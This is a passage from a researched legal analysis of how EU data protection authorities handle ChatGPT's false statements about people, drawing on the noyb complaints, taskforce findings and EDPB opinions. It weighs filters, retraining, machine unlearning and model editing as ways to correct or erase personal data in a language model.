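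The DPC is now the authority most likely to answer those questions. On 25 September 2026 it published a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In its announcement, the Data Protection Commission (2026) says it dealt with companies, including OpenAI, on about 180 AI products and services. It says robust transparency is necessary because the technology is new and the processing is often opaque and complex. It also says its work significantly improved transparency, though most of its engagements with these companies ended in recommendations.

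This kind of supervision is voluntary and separate from a formal inquiry. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) describes it as a way to influence a product's design before processing starts. OpenAI's presence on the list therefore does not mean that the DPC has investigated or approved its 2023 notices.

After the Data Protection Commission raised concerns about LinkedIn's plans for AI training, the company improved its notices and told users that they could object. The regulator also required LinkedIn to report within five months on how well the measures were working. Such a report could provide some of the evidence the taskforce asks for when it uses the word "demonstrably".

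According to Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026), the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China and for a privacy notice that did not name the countries involved or explain that staff there could access the data remotely. Like the Garante, the DPC expected a notice to describe what the company did with the data. In 2025 it also opened an inquiry into the social network X over AI training, according to its *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

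The DPC expects more cases involving AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Agents make the duty to inform harder to fulfil. If the football club's secretary connects an agent to her email, its provider can show her a notice, but it has no similar chance to inform the parents and players who write to her.

### The Digital Omnibus

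In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They can alter OpenAI's duties only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

One proposed article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing test. They would have to be more transparent and give people an unconditional right to object. The treasurer would no longer need to give reasons for objecting, but he would still have to find out that OpenAI was using his data.

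Another change would relax Article 13 for controllers that have a clear and limited relationship with the person and whose activities are not data-intensive. OpenAI almost certainly would not qualify.

The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. In their Joint Opinion 2/2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change. The change would probably make little difference to the treasurer, whose full name is on the club's page. Someone who posts on the club's forum under a nickname could lose more, because a developer that could not identify her would not have to give her notice under the GDPR.

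## Correcting and deleting personal data in a language model

On 29 April 2024, a few weeks before the taskforce reported, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint did not name the man, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him.

Schrems had asked OpenAI to give him a copy of the data it held about him and to correct or delete the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block data on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it had processed, their sources or their recipients. noyb asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to answer the access request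 and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

No authority has decided the case, which noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed as pending two years and five months after filing. OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the Austrian authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish DPC passed the case to a complaint-handling unit.

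### The Norwegian complaint

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public role. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes were invented, but according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT correctly stated his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he complained to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

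noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, so that it gave accurate results about him. It also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that it had since added online search, which improves accuracy. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could look him up. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may nevertheless remain in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others.

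noyb had complained only about the American company, arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly did sales work, but the case still went to Ireland. A footnote in the taskforce report had already said that authorities should transfer cases about continuing infringements to the new lead authority, as the Cross-Border Data Forum notes. The DPC was in charge by the end of June 2025, according to noyb's case log. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, the complaint was still pending.

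Holmen might also have a claim for defamation. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), a legal paper, treats libel law as a possible but imperfect remedy, because it differs between countries and focuses on damages rather than on preventing further false statements. The paper describes rectification and erasure as more promising, if companies can carry them out.

### What the taskforce expected of OpenAI

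The taskforce called it "imperative" that people can exercise their rights easily. It observed, in a passage quoted by Global Relay, that OpenAI "suggests users to shift from rectification to erasure" when ChatGPT's technical complexity makes correction unfeasible. Articles 16 and 17 of the GDPR create separate rights, so the person making the request should normally choose between them. A public figure who wants ChatGPT to give his correct date of birth gains little if it stops answering questions about him.

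According to Ashurst, the taskforce accepted that people have limited practical means of intervening in ChatGPT's processing, and wanted OpenAI to keep improving how people can exercise their rights. Article 12 requires a controller to make exercising those rights easy. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* quotes the report's passage on Article 25, which requires a controller to build data protection into its systems, both when it decides how to process data and during the processing itself.

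Article 25 also helps to explain why the taskforce would not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. If OpenAI cannot correct a date because of how it built ChatGPT, the obstacle comes from its own design. But this does not settle what OpenAI must do about a model that already exists. The accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", and Article 25 takes account of cost and the state of the art. OpenAI can therefore still argue about which steps are reasonable, though it cannot claim to be exempt on the ground that none of them works perfectly.

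William Fry explains that the taskforce distinguished ChatGPT's input data from its output data when assessing accuracy. The taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But users are likely to believe ChatGPT's answers about people, so OpenAI has to comply with the accuracy principle for its output too.

The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users explicitly that answers may be biased or made up. Such warnings help users interpret the answers, but the taskforce found them "not sufficient" to satisfy the accuracy principle, according to Silicon Republic. This seems right, because a warning may make a careful reader check the story about Holmen, but it doesn't help Holmen if his neighbour believes the story. The taskforce did not say how accurate the answers must be.

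### Why there is no record to edit

In a language model, the parameters that help produce one person's date of birth also help produce other people's dates of birth and ordinary sentences, so there is no separate field that someone could overwrite to correct the date.

*AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report that the EDPB commissioned from Kris Shrishak and received in March 2024, gives several reasons why developers cannot simply trace the date back to its source. Developers do not know how a particular text affected the model's parameters, and even estimating this takes a lot of computation. They train on texts in random order, so two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Each adjustment to the parameters also depends on all the earlier ones, so a page used early in training can influence everything the model learns later.

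The model may have invented the wrong date instead of memorising it from a web page. In *Models in the dark*, a review of research and regulators' guidance, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) conclude that a controller has to examine the model itself, because the training data do not show what it has retained or may invent.

### What OpenAI could do about the date

OpenAI could easily delete pages with the wrong date from its training data, but finding them can be difficult, as a Dutch access request from June 2023 shows. According to the *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) from the Data Protection Commission (DPC), OpenAI told the person that its training data had no index by individual. OpenAI could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It found no match for the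 address and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The person had told OpenAI they were still dissatisfied but did not respond when the DPC asked whether they accepted the outcome, so the DPC treated the complaint as settled.

Deleting pages changes only future models. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Microsoft product manager Divija Kota writes that privacy teams delete the source data, exclude the person from later training and leave existing models as they are. If the model invented the date, there is no page to delete, and removing accurate pages about the man could make later models more likely to guess.

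An output filter is faster than changing the model because it only stops an answer from reaching the user. OpenAI now lets anyone, with or without an account, use a form to ask it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, applicants must prove their identity, provide links to the chats and explain what is wrong. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, taking into account any public role they have.

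OpenAI says it cannot investigate disputed facts independently. A birth certificate should settle a date of birth, but Holmen would have needed evidence that a crime had never happened. The form also offers only removal, even when the information is inaccurate. OpenAI still directs people to erasure when ChatGPT gets their date of birth wrong, two years after the taskforce remarked on this practice.

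Filters cost little, but users have found ways around them, and the wrong date can remain in the model. Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be more than an emergency measure for cases where every other measure would be disproportionate. That may be too strict for an invented date of birth, because most of the harm comes from people seeing it, which a reliable filter would prevent. The main weakness of filters is that they cannot supply the right date, though ChatGPT can if it searches the web and finds an accurate page.

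To remove a text's influence completely, a developer can delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Shrishak considers this an effective way to implement rectification and erasure, but it is very expensive for large models, and the developer must still have the original training data. Even after retraining, the new model could generate another wrong date.

Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a person can demand that a developer fully retrain a model. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Graßhoff and colleagues quote, argue that Article 17 supports such a request because no other method has a theoretically proven guarantee. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, says a company may in principle refuse because of the cost. For a single date of birth, the CNIL's position is more realistic. A developer could instead collect requests and apply them all when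 it trains its next model. Shrishak describes a version of this approach that also uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of data can affect the model.

Another way to reduce the work of retraining is to split the training data. In a method called SISA, the developer divides the data into parts, with each text in only one part, and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers. To delete a page, the developer retrains only the model whose data contained it. With 20 equal parts, this would take roughly a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data.

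The saving disappears if pages with a public figure's wrong date are spread across all 20 parts. A developer could put the texts that people are most likely to want deleted in the same part, as Shrishak suggests. But the developer has to adopt SISA before training, so it cannot repair an existing model. Models each trained on only a twentieth of the text will probably also perform worse than one trained on all of it.

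Approximate machine unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. For example, a developer might train it a little further to make the wrong date an improbable answer. This needs far less computing than retraining but is hard to verify. One test is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. If the attacker does no better than chance, the developer counts the deletion as successful. Shrishak considers this test unreliable because a well-built model may resist the attack whether or not the developer has removed anything.

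Approximate unlearning may leave traces of the data, and a model's performance can deteriorate sharply as developers remove more. It can also expose the removed data, such as a person's date of birth, to someone who can query the model before and after the change and compare the answers. Graßhoff and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered removed data this way with high confidence.

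The fine-tuning that noyb requested for Holmen would be a remedy of this kind. But noyb argues that he could be certain of complete erasure only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. An order to fine-tune might therefore grant noyb's request without resolving its main concern.

Model editing aims to replace the wrong date with the right one. Researchers look for the parameters that most affect how the model completes a phrase such as "he was born on", and change them to make the correct date the most probable answer. A single edit takes little computing and leaves most of the model unchanged. However, the model may then answer a direct question correctly and still calculate the man's age from the old date. Large numbers of edits can also make unrelated answers worse. Even so, editing comes closest to the correction that Schrems wanted, and a company that calls correction impossible should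 have to explain why it cannot use editing.

Changing one model does not change others derived from it. Article 19 requires a controller to tell recipients of the data about any correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But according to Graßhoff and colleagues, companies in the AI supply chain often know only their immediate suppliers and customers. They call the derived models that cannot be traced "models in the dark".

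### Does a model contain personal data?

OpenAI has to correct or delete data in the model itself only if the model contains personal data. The Hamburg authority argued in a discussion paper, which Moerel and Storm criticise, that language models contain no personal data. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the authority distinguished a chatbot such as ChatGPT from the language model inside it, and reasoned that the model no longer stores its training texts, or stores them only as fragments. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position.

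On this view, people can still ask for their data to be erased from a training dataset, a prompt or an answer. OpenAI would have to address the wrong date when ChatGPT produced it, but could leave the model's parameters unchanged. A reliable output filter could then satisfy an erasure request, and unlearning would be unnecessary.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB left it to authorities to assess case by case whether a model is anonymous. A developer that claims anonymity must show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. The EDPB said that people's data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer did not design it to reveal information about them (quoted in Graßhoff et al.). If OpenAI cannot prove that its model is anonymous, the rights to rectification and erasure extend to the model, and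 a filter alone may not satisfy them.

The EDPB's approach is more convincing for well-known people. If a model can give a prime minister's date of birth without searching the web, it must have retained that information in some usable form. Hamburg's argument is stronger when a model invents a date for someone obscure, because the answer reveals nothing from the training data. Neither approach resolves noyb's complaints, since ChatGPT's answers about Schrems and Holmen are personal data whether or not the model itself contains any.

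A request to change the model could still fail under the EDPB's approach. The GDPR lets a controller refuse if it can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, and the CNIL thinks developers will usually be in this position with their models. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this exception would create a dangerous loophole. Such a reading would also come close to the excuse the taskforce rejected. Someone like Schrems has a good reply to a refusal. Article 11 lets people supply extra information that identifies them, and he can provide his name and a prompt that produces the wrong date.

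### The EDPB's review of erasure

In February 2026 the EDPB published the results of a much wider review of how organisations handle erasure. According to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 authorities took part and 764 controllers answered their questions. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". They identified seven recurring problems:

- missing or outdated procedures for handling requests;
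- too little staff training;
- poor information for the people concerned;
- misuse of the exceptions that allow a refusal;
- unclear retention periods;
- personal data left in back-ups;
- anonymisation that does not really make people unidentifiable.

None of the seven is about AI models, and the respondents were mostly unlike OpenAI. Public bodies gave 431 of the answers, about half of which came from local authorities, and most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide for 2024 alone, of which the company met 739,248 at least in part. Those figures do not separate requests about ChatGPT's answers from requests about users' own accounts, which probably made up the great majority.

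The findings on back-ups are the most relevant to language models. Some controllers said they could not remove one person's data from a back-up that they had to preserve as a whole. The EDPB accepted that changing a back-up may not always be advisable, but said organisations should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, when they restore the data. A developer could similarly keep a list of requests and apply it before each new training run. The comparison is limited, because a back-up normally sits unused, while millions of people can question a model every day until its developer replaces it.
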